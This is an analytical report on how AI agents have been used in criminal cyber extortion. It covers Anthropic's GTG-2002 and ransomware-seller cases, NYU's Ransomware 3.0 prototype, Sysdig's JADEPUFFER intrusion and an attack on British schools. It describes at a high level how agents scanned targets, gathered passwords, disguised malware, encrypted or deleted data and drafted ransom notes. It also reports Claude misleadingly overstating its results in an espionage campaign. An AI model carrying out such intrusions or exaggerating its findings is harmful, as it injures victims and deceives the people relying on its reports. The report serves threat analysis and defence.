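# AI Agents in Criminal Cyber Extortion: Lower Skill Requirements and Their Effect on the Threat

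## What is cyber extortion, and what skills has it required?

Cyber extortion is the crime of demanding payment by threatening to withhold or destroy a victim's data or systems, or to publish the data. Its victims have included hospitals, local councils, carmakers and a fuel pipeline. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, traced about $820 million in payments to ransomware groups in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The damage is far greater than the ransoms. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone cost more than $2.5 billion.

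Cyber extortion takes three forms. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a secret key, which the attacker then sells. In data-theft extortion, the attacker steals data and threatens to publish it, without encrypting anything. In double extortion, the attacker copies the files, encrypts the originals and threatens to publish the copies. Good backups let a victim recover from encryption but don't prevent the attacker from publishing stolen files. Many people call all three forms "ransomware", although CyberScoop noted in 2026 that an attack without encryption is not technically ransomware.

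### From locked files to stolen files

Joseph Popp, an evolutionary biologist, wrote the first documented ransomware, the AIDS Trojan, in 1989. It hid directories and scrambled file names once a computer had started ninety times. The modern ransomware business began in 2013 with CryptoLocker. Its makers combined payment in cryptocurrency with strong public-key encryption, in which one key locks the files and a different key, held by the attacker, unlocks them. This combination made ransomware commercially viable, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. Gangs still aimed mainly at single computers, but in 2018 the two agencies saw them move to the networks of large organisations, where one victim could pay far more.

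Gangs next began publishing stolen files. They had threatened victims with this for years but had never done it, Lawrence Abrams, founder of the victim-assistance site BleepingComputer, told Krebs on Security (2019). In November 2019 the gang behind the Maze ransomware carried out the threat. It demanded 300 bitcoins, then about $2.3 million, from Allied Universal, an American security staffing company, and released 700 megabytes of the company's data on a hacking forum when no payment came. Check Point Research's *Ransomware Evolved* describes this as one of the first published cases of double extortion. Other gangs adopted the method within months.

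Some groups have since stopped using encryption. *Out of the Crypt* (2026), by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports encryption in 78% of the team's extortion cases from 2025, down from roughly 90% or more from 2021 to 2024. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* explains that encryption takes more work than data theft and is more likely to be detected.

The shift from encryption to data theft alone may reverse. Only 15% of victims who faced data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), which draws on the firm's work for extortion victims. Earlier in the year, Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) predicted that attackers might return to encryption because it gets more victims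 to pay. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* offers some support for this prediction, reporting that attackers succeeded in encrypting data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% the year before. Extortionists therefore have reason to be skilled at both data theft and encryption.

### The eight stages of an attack

Much of what outsiders know about the labour behind an attack comes from the criminals' own records. In February 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked more than 168,000 internal messages from Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analyses those messages. In May 2025 a hacker published the management database of LockBit, another large group, and *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses it in a similar way. Using these and other sources, we can follow an attack through eight stages and describe what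 each required before AI.

1. Choosing targets took commercial judgement. Most criminals do not start with a particular company in mind. They collect access to many networks and then filter for the victims most able to pay, using company registers and business databases, as the NCSC describes. Conti employed a four-person team for intelligence work of this general kind.

2. Getting in took technical or linguistic skill, depending on the route. One attacker looks for a device with a known flaw or a weak password; another writes an email that persuades an employee to open the door. Conti, whose members worked in Russian, advertised for people who could write good letters to individual recipients, preferably in the United States. The bar was often low all the same: the NCSC attributes most incidents to poor security housekeeping, such as missing updates, and few to sophisticated technique.

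3. Spreading took the most technical skill and the most patience. From one machine the attacker had to gain wider powers over the network and reach the backups. This could take days or weeks, according to *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021), which gives a mean of 43 days in 2019 between an intruder's arrival and discovery. Some of those days were surely idle, so the figure overstates the labour.

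4. Taking data required modest technical skill and a good deal of reading. Copying files is easy. Somebody then had to work out which of them the victim would pay to keep private.

5. Locking systems took software development. The NCSC considers ransomware fairly easy to write, but reliable ransomware is another matter, and some victims in LockBit's chats complained that they could not decrypt their files.

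6. Setting the demand was commercial work again. LockBit's attackers searched the stolen files for insurance contracts and bank statements, then told victims that their policy would cover the price.

7. Negotiating took language, nerve and time. Castaño and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages from 51 chats by meaning and found the same moves recurring: an introduction and a demand, a free test decryption, haggling over the price, threats to destroy or share the data. Much of it followed a script.

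8. Collecting the money took specifically criminal skill: moving cryptocurrency through several hands and turning it into spendable cash without leading the police to the door. Not everyone was good at it. Conti's members sent millions of dollars to exchanges that check their customers' identity.

Half of these stages, the first and the last three, depend mainly on something other than computing. A gifted programmer with poor English and no way to launder money could not run the whole crime alone, and neither could an experienced fraudster who had never managed a network.

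### Buying the missing skill

Criminals solved this problem long before AI by trading with one another. In ransomware as a service, developers lease their ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and pay a fee or a share of the ransom. The model was first reported in 2016 and became widespread in 2019. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) reports that it gave lower-skilled affiliates techniques that only highly skilled criminals had possessed, and that it removed the initial cost of developing ransomware. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to customers, who carry out the rest of the attack. Qilin, a ransomware service, has also offered its affiliates consultations on negotiation. Victims hire negotiators too, as *Showing the Receipts* (2024) describes, so both sides may have professional help.

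AI therefore continues an older trend toward lower skill requirements. In 2023, Britain's security minister wrote in the foreword to the NCSC's paper that causing havoc no longer required advanced knowledge of computing. He attributed this to ransomware as a service and did not mention AI.

Entry prices were modest. The NCSC found stolen logins typically selling for under $100 and complete ransomware code for as little as $2,000. BetaNews' *How access to company networks is sold on the dark web* reports figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that access to a company network cost just over $2,700 on average, though nearly 40% of offers were between $500 and $1,000. Other researchers have since recorded falling prices. LockBit sold entry-level membership for $777, and 62 of the 75 user accounts in its database were labelled "newbie".

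Most of the newbies who bought cheap entry to LockBit do not seem to have turned it into ransoms. LockBit's database covers a little over four months, and Castaño and colleagues found only 19 addresses in its ransom chats that had received any bitcoin, about 6.8 bitcoins in all. Some victims may have paid in Monero, a currency that is harder to trace.

Employing skilled people cost much more than renting their products. One Conti manager budgeted $146,294 a month for a team of 81, about $1,800 each, and that team was only one part of the organisation. Gray and colleagues traced $31.2 million in the group's wages and expenses, against $77.9 million in income.

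Affiliates also gave the developers a share of each ransom. According to the NCSC, this share was about 45% until competition between services drove it down. SecurityWeek reports that developers typically receive 20% and affiliates 80%, and the LockBit payments that Castaño and colleagues traced were split almost exactly that way. Accounts of Conti differ. Gray and colleagues found that the group kept between 5% and 40% of each payment, most often 20%, while the NCSC understood that Conti paid most of its attackers a salary and a commission and kept the larger part of the profit. Both descriptions may be true of different attacks, since Gray and colleagues inferred their percentages from 17 payment addresses.

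Partners could also steal from each other. On 1 March 2024 the BlackCat ransomware group received about $22 million, apparently from Change Healthcare, an American company that handles prescriptions and payments across the health system. Two days later, the affiliate who said he had supplied the access complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat had kept all the money, according to Krebs on Security (2024). He said he still held four terabytes of the company's data. BlackCat shut down, and a month later another group, RansomHub, threatened to publish the data unless somebody paid again. The man in charge of Conti left in early 2022 with most of the wage money, and a cryptocurrency wallet that British investigators linked to him held about $95 million.

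Each additional partner might also steal the ransom or expose everyone else. An aggrieved Conti affiliate published the group's training materials in 2021, and police infiltrated both BlackCat and LockBit. A criminal who got the same skill from software would not have to share the ransom with a partner or risk a partner's grudge, though the software might leave records with the company that runs it.

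### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to input. On its own, it can only produce text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a task.

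Suppose a woman asks an agent to sort 400 holiday photographs by city. The model requests a list of the files, and the harness fetches it. The file names are only numbers, so the model requests the location that the camera stored in each picture. Thirty pictures have no location, so the model assigns them to cities by comparing when they were taken with when neighbouring pictures were taken. It then has the harness create the folders and move the files. In a final check, it finds two pictures in the wrong folder and moves them. The woman typed one sentence and did not need to know that photographs can contain locations.

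A chatbot could have explained the same procedure to her, but she would have had to carry out every step herself, notice when one failed and describe the failure well enough to get useful advice. The agent's loop does that work too, so an agent can help a novice in ways that a good manual cannot.

The same arrangement can be used for criminal tasks. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have given models security tools and built agents that attempt penetration tests, the practice break-ins that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. A harness built for security testing or intrusion is called an attack framework, and criminals have used one called ARTEX. Agents have appeared in real extortion cases since 2025.

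### Four meanings of a lower barrier

The claim that AI "lowers the barrier" to cyber extortion can mean four different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

"Lower skill requirements" may mean four different things. An attacker may need less knowledge, which would bring in new criminals who could not have broken into a network before. An attack may need fewer people, with one criminal and an agent doing the work of a crew. The number of criminals might then stay the same, while each kept more of the ransom and had fewer partners to fear. An attack may take less time, so an expert who works twice as fast can attack twice as many victims without anyone becoming more capable. Finally, an attack may cost less money, so small organisations that were never worth attacking start to look profitable.

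Older criminal services reduced some of the knowledge, time and money that extortion required, but not all three. Affiliates who leased ransomware didn't need the knowledge or upfront money to write it, but somebody still had to spend days or weeks spreading through the victim's network. Buying access to a network from a broker saved knowledge and time but cost money.

Raz and colleagues expect AI to work in several of these ways at once. They foresee individuals with no background in malware using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, to carry out attacks. They also foresee established gangs using automation to reach victims who were previously unprofitable to attack. These are assumptions of a threat model in which the attacker already has a foothold on the victim's computer. They leave out spreading, negotiating and collecting the money,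 which required much of the old skill.

Criminals' practice had changed less by late 2026. Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, told a Dublin conference in November that ransomware groups had so far used AI mainly for speed and efficiency, such as picking out the most valuable files or handling the opening of a negotiation. Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reports that the overall process, from the access broker to double extortion, had not changed. McArdle expects it to change in 2027.

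## What did the first known cases with AI coding agents show?

In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, described two cases of criminals using its products for extortion. One criminal used an AI agent to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money. Another sold ransomware and apparently could not have written it without AI. Almost everything the public knows about either criminal comes from Anthropic.

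### One operator, seventeen organisations

Anthropic calls the first operator GTG-2002, a label from its own numbering of people and groups that misuse AI. The operator used Claude Code, a tool that lets software developers have Claude write and run programs from plain-language instructions. According to Anthropic, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator used stolen data for extortion and did not encrypt anything. One passage of Anthropic's report puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, but another puts some above $500,000.

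The operator prepared a file of standing instructions that gave Claude Code the same background in every session. It set out preferred attack methods, target priorities and a cover story about the purpose of the work. Anthropic describes the file as a guide to the operator's preferences and says Claude made many of the decisions itself, including how to enter a network, which data to take and how to word the demands.

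Claude Code largely automated the search for targets. It scanned thousands of systems that employees use to log in to company networks remotely, and sorted the results by country and type of technology. The operator seems to have had no particular victims in mind. Intrusions then began through compromised systems of this kind, according to Anthropic's later report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

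Claude Code also worked inside the victims' networks during the intrusions. It identified the most important servers, collected passwords and advised the operator on how to gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine. It rewrote attack programs to keep security software from recognising them, and when one disguise failed, it offered others. This help matters more than the help with scanning, because spreading through a network had been the hardest stage, while criminals had automated scanning long before.

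The model also read the stolen data, extracting and sorting thousands of records that included social security numbers, bank details, patients' medical information and defence documents under export controls. Victims' files were not locked, but ransom notes appeared on their screens when their machines started up.

Claude then analysed the stolen financial records to work out a suitable ransom. It wrote each victim a note that cited the organisation's finances, number of employees and industry regulations, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours with penalties for delay. It also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which listed ways to make money from the same theft: extorting the organisation, selling its data to other criminals, or extorting the people whose details were in the files.

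There is almost no information about the last two stages, negotiating and collecting the money. The notes gave each victim an address to write to, but Anthropic describes no replies, haggling or payments. Gizmodo noted that it was unclear how many organisations had paid, or how much, so the campaign may have earned a great deal or nothing.

Anthropic has described the division of labour between the operator and Claude in two ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both statements can be true if Klein meant only that Claude took part in every phase. In that case, the operator chose the crime, supplied the methods and priorities, and directed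 the work, while the model decided many of the details and carried them out.

### What "vibe hacking" means

Anthropic called this way of working "vibe hacking", a term it credited to security researchers. The phrase comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and pays little attention to how the code is built. In the criminal version, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operator sets a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and the model examines its surroundings, writes and runs programs, and keeps trying until the task is complete. Very often the operator does not understand the victim's systems.

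Hughes, Collier and Thomas, researchers connected with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, call the term misleading in their study of criminal forums, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). They argue that most of the model's work in such cases is fairly basic programming and not hacking in any sense. That seems too strong for GTG-2002, where the model was collecting passwords inside live networks.

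The word "vibe" fits the case less well. Hughes and colleagues distinguish vibe coding from "vibe engineering", in which an experienced user knows where the work should go and directs the tool in small steps, as a manager would. An operator who writes down an attack method and an order of priority for the agent to follow seems closer to that experienced user.

### The ransomware seller

In the second case, a person in Britain whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004 used Claude to develop and market ransomware. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400, and a full kit with a console for managing victims and the means to control infected machines cost $800. A program that disguises other software from security tools cost $1,200. The seller advertised these products to criminals while describing them as for education and research only.

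These prices were low for the market, though not startlingly so: the full kit cost about as much as entry-level membership of LockBit.

Anthropic analysed the software and judged it capable. It encrypted files on the victim's computer and on shared network drives, deleted the copies Windows keeps for recovery, and used several methods to avoid detection. Early versions had only basic encryption and evasion, but the seller kept prompting Claude and added more advanced ways of getting onto a victim's machine and controlling it.

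The case matters because, in Anthropic's assessment, the seller seemed unable to implement encryption, manipulate the inner workings of Windows or fix faults without Claude's help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the shorter announcement of the same findings, describes the seller as having "only basic coding skills".

The conclusion presumably rests on the seller's exchanges with Claude, which could reveal a good deal about the seller's ability, but Anthropic published none of them. For another case in the report, about North Koreans who used Claude to hold down remote programming jobs, it printed simulated examples of the workers' questions, some very basic. The examples for the ransomware seller are forum posts, which show what was for sale but not how well the seller could program.

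A person who has a model do all the programming may be unable to do it or may simply prefer not to. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well and still relied on Claude to write malware. Anthropic's investigators could probably tell the difference from what the two people typed, but outsiders cannot check their conclusion.

It is also unclear how much harm the ransomware did. Anthropic does not say how many sales were made or identify any attack in which a buyer used it. Soon after Schneier on Security published *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025), a commenter asked whether the malware worked and suggested that AI vendors tend to oversell their agents. The commenter offered no evidence, but there is still no public answer on sales or victims.

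### Which barriers were lower?

Anthropic drew the same broad lesson from both cases, that AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. A lower barrier could mean that an attack needs fewer people, less time, less knowledge or less money. The GTG-2002 case is mainly evidence about people and time, while the ransomware seller's case is mainly evidence about knowledge. Neither provides much evidence about money.

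Klein's summary of GTG-2002, as quoted by OODA Loop, was that one sophisticated criminal assisted by agents can now do work that might have required a team of them. That would considerably reduce the number of people needed. The GTG-2002 operator needed no ransomware developer, because nothing was encrypted, and apparently no intelligence staff like Conti's to research the victims.

The claim that the operator worked alone is an inference, because an AI provider can see user accounts and what is typed into them but not how many people are involved. According to Gizmodo, Klein said that the campaign appeared to come from an individual outside the United States, whereas the text that OODA Loop reproduces refers to a "cybercrime ring".

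The evidence on speed is suggestive but not conclusive. Spreading through a single network could once take weeks, so 17 organisations in a month looks very fast, but a campaign can "potentially affect" an organisation without completing an attack on it. Reports also differ on the dates. The Hacker News (2025) places the operation in July 2025, Anthropic later dated its findings to June, and Gizmodo reports that the campaign lasted over three months. If the operator took three months to reach 17 organisations, the pace was a third of what the August report implies.

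GTG-2002 is weak evidence that attackers need less knowledge, because Anthropic called the criminal sophisticated in its announcement. In the full report, however, Anthropic applies that word to the operation and argues that the complexity of an attack no longer reveals the attacker's skill. If so, some of the apparent sophistication may have been Claude's. The instruction file is better evidence of expertise, since its author had views about how to conduct an intrusion. The operator may have known some parts of the work well and relied on Claude for others.

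The ransomware seller is stronger evidence that AI lowered the knowledge required, if Anthropic judged the seller's abilities correctly. But the case covers only one of the eight stages, locking systems. The buyers still had to carry out the rest of the attack, and they could have leased ransomware from somebody else. AI therefore added a supplier to a market that already had many, which is a smaller change than turning a novice into an extortionist.

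The seller may have been unusual. Hughes and colleagues drew on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found that low-skilled users gained little from vibe coding compared with ready-made scripts. People who were already skilled got most of the programming benefit. The study covers the ordinary criminal underground but not organised crime groups or states, so it is better evidence about the seller, who advertised on forums, than about GTG-2002.

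Anthropic did not publish what either criminal spent. The seller's low prices might reflect cheap AI labour or the difficulty of selling an unknown brand of ransomware.

### How far to trust a provider's account

An AI provider can read a criminal's instructions and the model's replies, while investigators at the victim's office find traces of the intrusion and may never learn that a model was involved. Anthropic's investigators also get leads from intelligence partners and public sources, according to *Threat Intelligence*, its page on how they work. But Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude. It could therefore miss other software the criminal ran, access bought beforehand and payments made afterwards.

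Accounts of the 17 organisations show how this uncertainty can get lost. The full report describes the campaign as "potentially affecting" them, the announcement says the operator targeted them, and The Japan Times (2025) says the scheme "impacted" them. If Anthropic read the activity correctly, the operator took data from at least four: a defence contractor, a financial institution and at least two healthcare providers. For the rest, the public cannot tell whether the operator stole data or only tried to.

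In November 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude had considerably more autonomy than in the GTG-2002 case. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, but Anthropic validated only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude had frequently overstated its findings, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The GTG-2002 operator may have received similarly exaggerated reports, and an investigator who relied on them would overcount the victims. Anthropic did not say how many of the 17 GTG-2002 intrusions it had confirmed.

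The ransom note, profit plan and attack summaries in the August report are simulations that Anthropic's staff wrote for demonstration after studying the real operation. They show what the investigators believed had happened, but they are the report's least useful material as evidence because nobody can check them against a victim's files.

Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon, and that AI companies generally keep the underlying data private. A story about a dangerous criminal use of Claude embarrasses Anthropic, but it also advertises Claude's capabilities. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* takes the other side, arguing that security professionals complained for years that companies hid their breaches, and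 that some now dismiss AI companies' disclosures as marketing.

Forrester is right that publication is better than silence, but critics wanted reports they could use. After the November report, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders recognise an attack on their own systems. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately and had chosen not to publish them. Jen Easterly, a former head of America's cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concern about transparency. The August report also gives outsiders very little to look for in the GTG-2002 case. The seller's case is easier to check, because Anthropic named the forums and reproduced some of the advertisements.

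In both cases, no victim appears to have been named or to have spoken publicly, and no arrest appears to have been announced. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with partners and authorities, so private confirmation may exist. Victims of data theft also have good reasons to keep quiet, so their silence is only weak evidence that the attacks failed.

In September 2026, Anthropic described further extortion of this kind by several operators it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. Their use of Claude often resembled vibe hacking, and one of them went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. Across the cyber operations in that report, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. These cases make it less likely that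 GTG-2002 was misinterpreted or a one-off, though they also come from Anthropic and rest on the same kind of evidence.

The published cases also give little indication of how common such attacks are, since Anthropic selects the most notable ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a broader study from inside the company, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users, 560, had sought help developing malware, as the ransomware seller did. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network, as GTG-2002 did. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the true proportions may differ.

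## Has an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack on its own?

The operator in the GTG-2002 case directed Claude throughout the campaign. Others have since tried to leave more of the attack to an AI model, first in a university laboratory and then, it seems, on a company's live databases.

### Ransomware 3.0 in the laboratory

In 2025 Raz and colleagues, at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, built a prototype to test whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack on its own. They tried it on three kinds of system: a Windows personal computer, a company web server and a small industrial controller of the kind that runs factory machinery. For each system they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files. Ten files in each set looked sensitive, such as tax returns on the personal computer, staff records on the server and safety settings on the controller. They ran the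 attack separately with two open-weight models from OpenAI, one about six times as large as the other.

The models were better at routine work than at judgement. Both listed about 98% of the files on a machine, but the larger model recognised 69% of the sensitive ones and the smaller model 63%. On the controller, both missed more than half of the sensitive files, perhaps because a settings file can be vital to a machine without containing anything obviously private.

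Each model also had to decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files. The researchers thought theft suited the personal computer, encryption suited the server and destruction suited the controller. The models made the same choices in every run except one, in which the smaller model chose both theft and encryption. Destruction worked in 95% of runs and encryption in 85%, but theft worked in fewer than two-thirds.

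The smaller model's encryption code followed the encryption standard correctly in only one of the eight runs that counted as successful. Raz and colleagues think an attacker could allow for most of the errors when decrypting, but that a few might make the files impossible to recover. Victims would have little reason to pay if their files could not be restored.

The larger model made fewer mistakes but refused more often. It read out the contents of the sensitive files in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine, while the smaller model did so in at least 90%. The refusals did not stop the attack, since files can be encrypted without knowing what is in them. In the one run the researchers describe in detail, the model refused to read the files, encrypted nine of the ten anyway and produced a ransom note with no personal details. This seems to contradict their general claim that both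 models consistently produced personalised notes.

In the experiment, the models worked without human help through three of the eight stages: taking data, locking systems and setting the demand. But the researchers had fixed the order of the steps, and the experiment left out breaking in, spreading, negotiating and collecting the money. The success rates are out of date because much more capable models have appeared since.

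### How a university project became "PromptLock"

The prototype became famous by accident. The university team had uploaded it during testing to VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for antivirus programs to check, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ESET, a security company based in Bratislava, found it there without knowing where it came from. On 27 August, ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered a new type of ransomware, which it named PromptLock and called the first to be powered by AI.

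According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that the ransomware came from NYU. On 3 September, ESET added a note to its post saying that the prototype closely resembled the samples it had found.

Infosecurity Magazine describes an initial belief that the samples were criminal malware, but ESET's first announcement already described PromptLock as a proof of concept and did not claim that anyone had used it in an attack. ESET also warned in that announcement that the threat was "very real", and a reader who saw only the words "first AI-powered ransomware" could easily have assumed that a gang had used it on victims. ESET still maintains that PromptLock is the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That may be true, but nobody can tell from a file on VirusTotal alone who made it or whether it has been used in an attack.

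### JADEPUFFER

Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an actual intrusion. Its director of threat research, Clark (2026), described it in *JADEPUFFER* on 1 July 2026 as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model drove from end to end. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* dates the attack to late June.

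The attacker got in through a publicly known flaw in an internet-facing server for building AI applications. The agent then searched for passwords and keys, explored the internal network and reached its real target, a separate server that held a company's production databases. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, which the company's programs use to find and work with one another, and deleted the originals. It left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code from the operation.

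Most of the attention has gone to one short episode, in which the agent failed to log in to an administrator's account it had created. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations. Thirty-one seconds after the failure it deleted the account and created it again without the error, and the login worked eleven seconds after that. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the result, find the cause and write the correction.

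The attack was poorly executed as extortion. The agent's code generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so by Clark's account the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The ransom note also said that customer data had been encrypted, but the code Clark describes encrypted only the configuration records and deleted other databases.

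A ransom payment might not have reached the attacker. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from developers' documentation, but it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years. Clark cannot tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger, or whether the operator controls it.

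There is no good evidence of data theft either. The agent's code included a comment that the data had already been copied to another server, but Clark found nothing to confirm this, although he was less cautious with CyberScoop, referring to "the staging server used for the stolen data". ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal activity online, concluded that autonomous agents were still unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that do not work. The smaller model had the same weakness in the laboratory, where it was easier to encrypt data than to do so reversibly.

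### How investigators recognise an agent

Investigators seldom see the attacker's own computer, so they have to infer whether an agent was involved from the commands that reach the victim. Clark relies on four signs.

The code was full of plain-language comments that explained each step and noted which databases were most valuable and which was the largest. People rarely annotate code they will run once and throw away, while language models do so by default. The comments are therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weak evidence that a model ran the attack, because a person can ask a chatbot for code and paste it in.

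Speed is better evidence of that. Nobody could have copied an error message into a chatbot, read the reply and pasted in the answer in twelve seconds, at least not repeatedly. An ordinary script can also retry quickly, but only in ways its author foresaw. In JADEPUFFER, the corrections suited the particular failure. For instance, when links between databases prevented a deletion, the next piece of code dealt with the links.

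The agent also acted on ordinary prose that it found on the target, in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Clark reports the same behaviour in sessions weeks apart. Such behaviour would rule out a simple scanning program, but not a person. Clark does not publish the text or say what the agent did in response. The fourth sign, the Bitcoin address, is the weakest, and Clark himself calls it unresolved.

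Clark describes the prose as "planted", and the attacker returned to the same entry server after Sysdig published its findings. Both suggest that the server was a decoy for studying intruders, although Clark does not call it one. A decoy would explain Sysdig's detailed record, but it would also mean that the company saw the attack on the databases only through the code that passed through the entry server. Sysdig has not named the victim, and no account from the victim's side has appeared.

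None of these signs identifies the model. CyberScoop wrote that Sysdig had found evidence of several models, because the agent had accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. But Clark's report lists such keys among the things the agent was looking for on the entry server, so accessing them doesn't show that the agent ran on any of those companies' models.

### What the person did

In coverage of the case, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* that it was billed as an attack "with no human directing it".

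Clark then clarified to CyberScoop that "a human still set up and pointed the operation". That person had chosen the victim and provided the infrastructure, including the server that controlled the attack. IT Pro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reported the same clarification. By August, the notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) described the operation as "one of the first documented cases" and as directed by a threat actor.

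Someone aimed the agent at a particular company, so Constantin's wording cannot be true. Clark's claim that the model drove the attack from end to end can still be true if "end to end" means from the break-in to the ransom note.

The person had probably also supplied the administrator's password that the agent used to log in to the database server. The agent did not find the password during the attack, and Clark's original report says only that its origin is unknown. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained it in an earlier compromise, and IT Pro states outright that a person found the initial credentials. The inference is reasonable, but Sysdig did not observe an earlier compromise. If it is correct, the agent started with full control of the databases, and gaining that control is most of the work in many attacks.

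It is also unclear how closely the person directed the agent, because Clark had no access to its instructions. They might have been a single sentence or, as in the GTG-2002 case, a file of preferred methods and priorities.

The operator returned in July with improved ransomware. In a second report, *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) identified the same contact address in the new program, which could encrypt about 180 types of file and was designed especially for AI models and their training data. It protected its keys with the public-key method that had made CryptoLocker profitable, so the attacker could in principle sell a working key.

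The first attempt to deliver this ransomware failed. The agent then wrote and revised a series of scripts to get it onto the machine by another route, and had a complete version in just over five minutes. Clark sees the same pattern of failure and correction as in June, applied to a harder problem. He again found no evidence of data theft.

He does not say who wrote the new ransomware. A model may have written it, or the operator may have written or bought it. Whatever its origin, somebody obtained a professional tool between the two attacks that fixed the worst fault in the first. The second campaign is good evidence that the agent could solve problems during an intrusion, but it does not show that the operator was doing any less.

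### The attack on British schools

In November 2026 Bitdefender, another security company, described an attack in which a person and a model seem to have taken turns. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes how an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a school in Britain and then reached others in the same estate. Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker mostly used tools that come with Windows, along with a few public ones. Baciu found nothing new among these tools.

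Some of the commands looked like a model's work. In one, the attacker tried to contact the school's backup software in a way that did not match the manufacturer's documentation, a typical mistake for a model working from memory. The attacker's scripts had revision numbers and labelled their output.

The timing of the commands was more revealing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. A version with one small change followed after 49 seconds, and a complete rewrite for a different Windows tool came 47 seconds after that. A person can repeat a command in a moment but needs a while to rewrite one, whereas this attacker took about as long to do either.

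Baciu found this pattern across nine retries. The gap was always between 40 and 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change, but several minutes passed when the attacker moved on to a new task. Before the retries on 13 September, commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of a person reading the results and deciding what to do next. Baciu concludes that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

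The model may have been most useful in linking the schools' separate directories of user accounts, so that an account from one would work in another. The steps must be done in the right order, and one wrong detail stops the process. The work is also conspicuous, because such links rarely change. Baciu thinks this work suits a model well, since it involves reading an error and trying again, but labels this an interpretation, not a finding.

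Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it could not determine which model the attacker used or whether the model ran on the attacker's own hardware or on a company's servers. The schools' computers could show when a command arrived and what it did, but not where a person or a model had written it. Baciu acknowledges that a person may have been copying instructions and results between a model and the school's network.

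A person may have been copying errors into a chatbot and pasting back its answers, and this possibility deserves more weight than it has received. Each exchange would take roughly a minute whether the answer changed one word or the whole command, which would produce steady gaps like the 40 to 101 seconds observed. The gaps suggest that a model wrote the corrections, but they do not show that software was running them without a person in between, and nine retries are a small sample. JADEPUFFER's twelve-second response is much harder to explain by manual copying.

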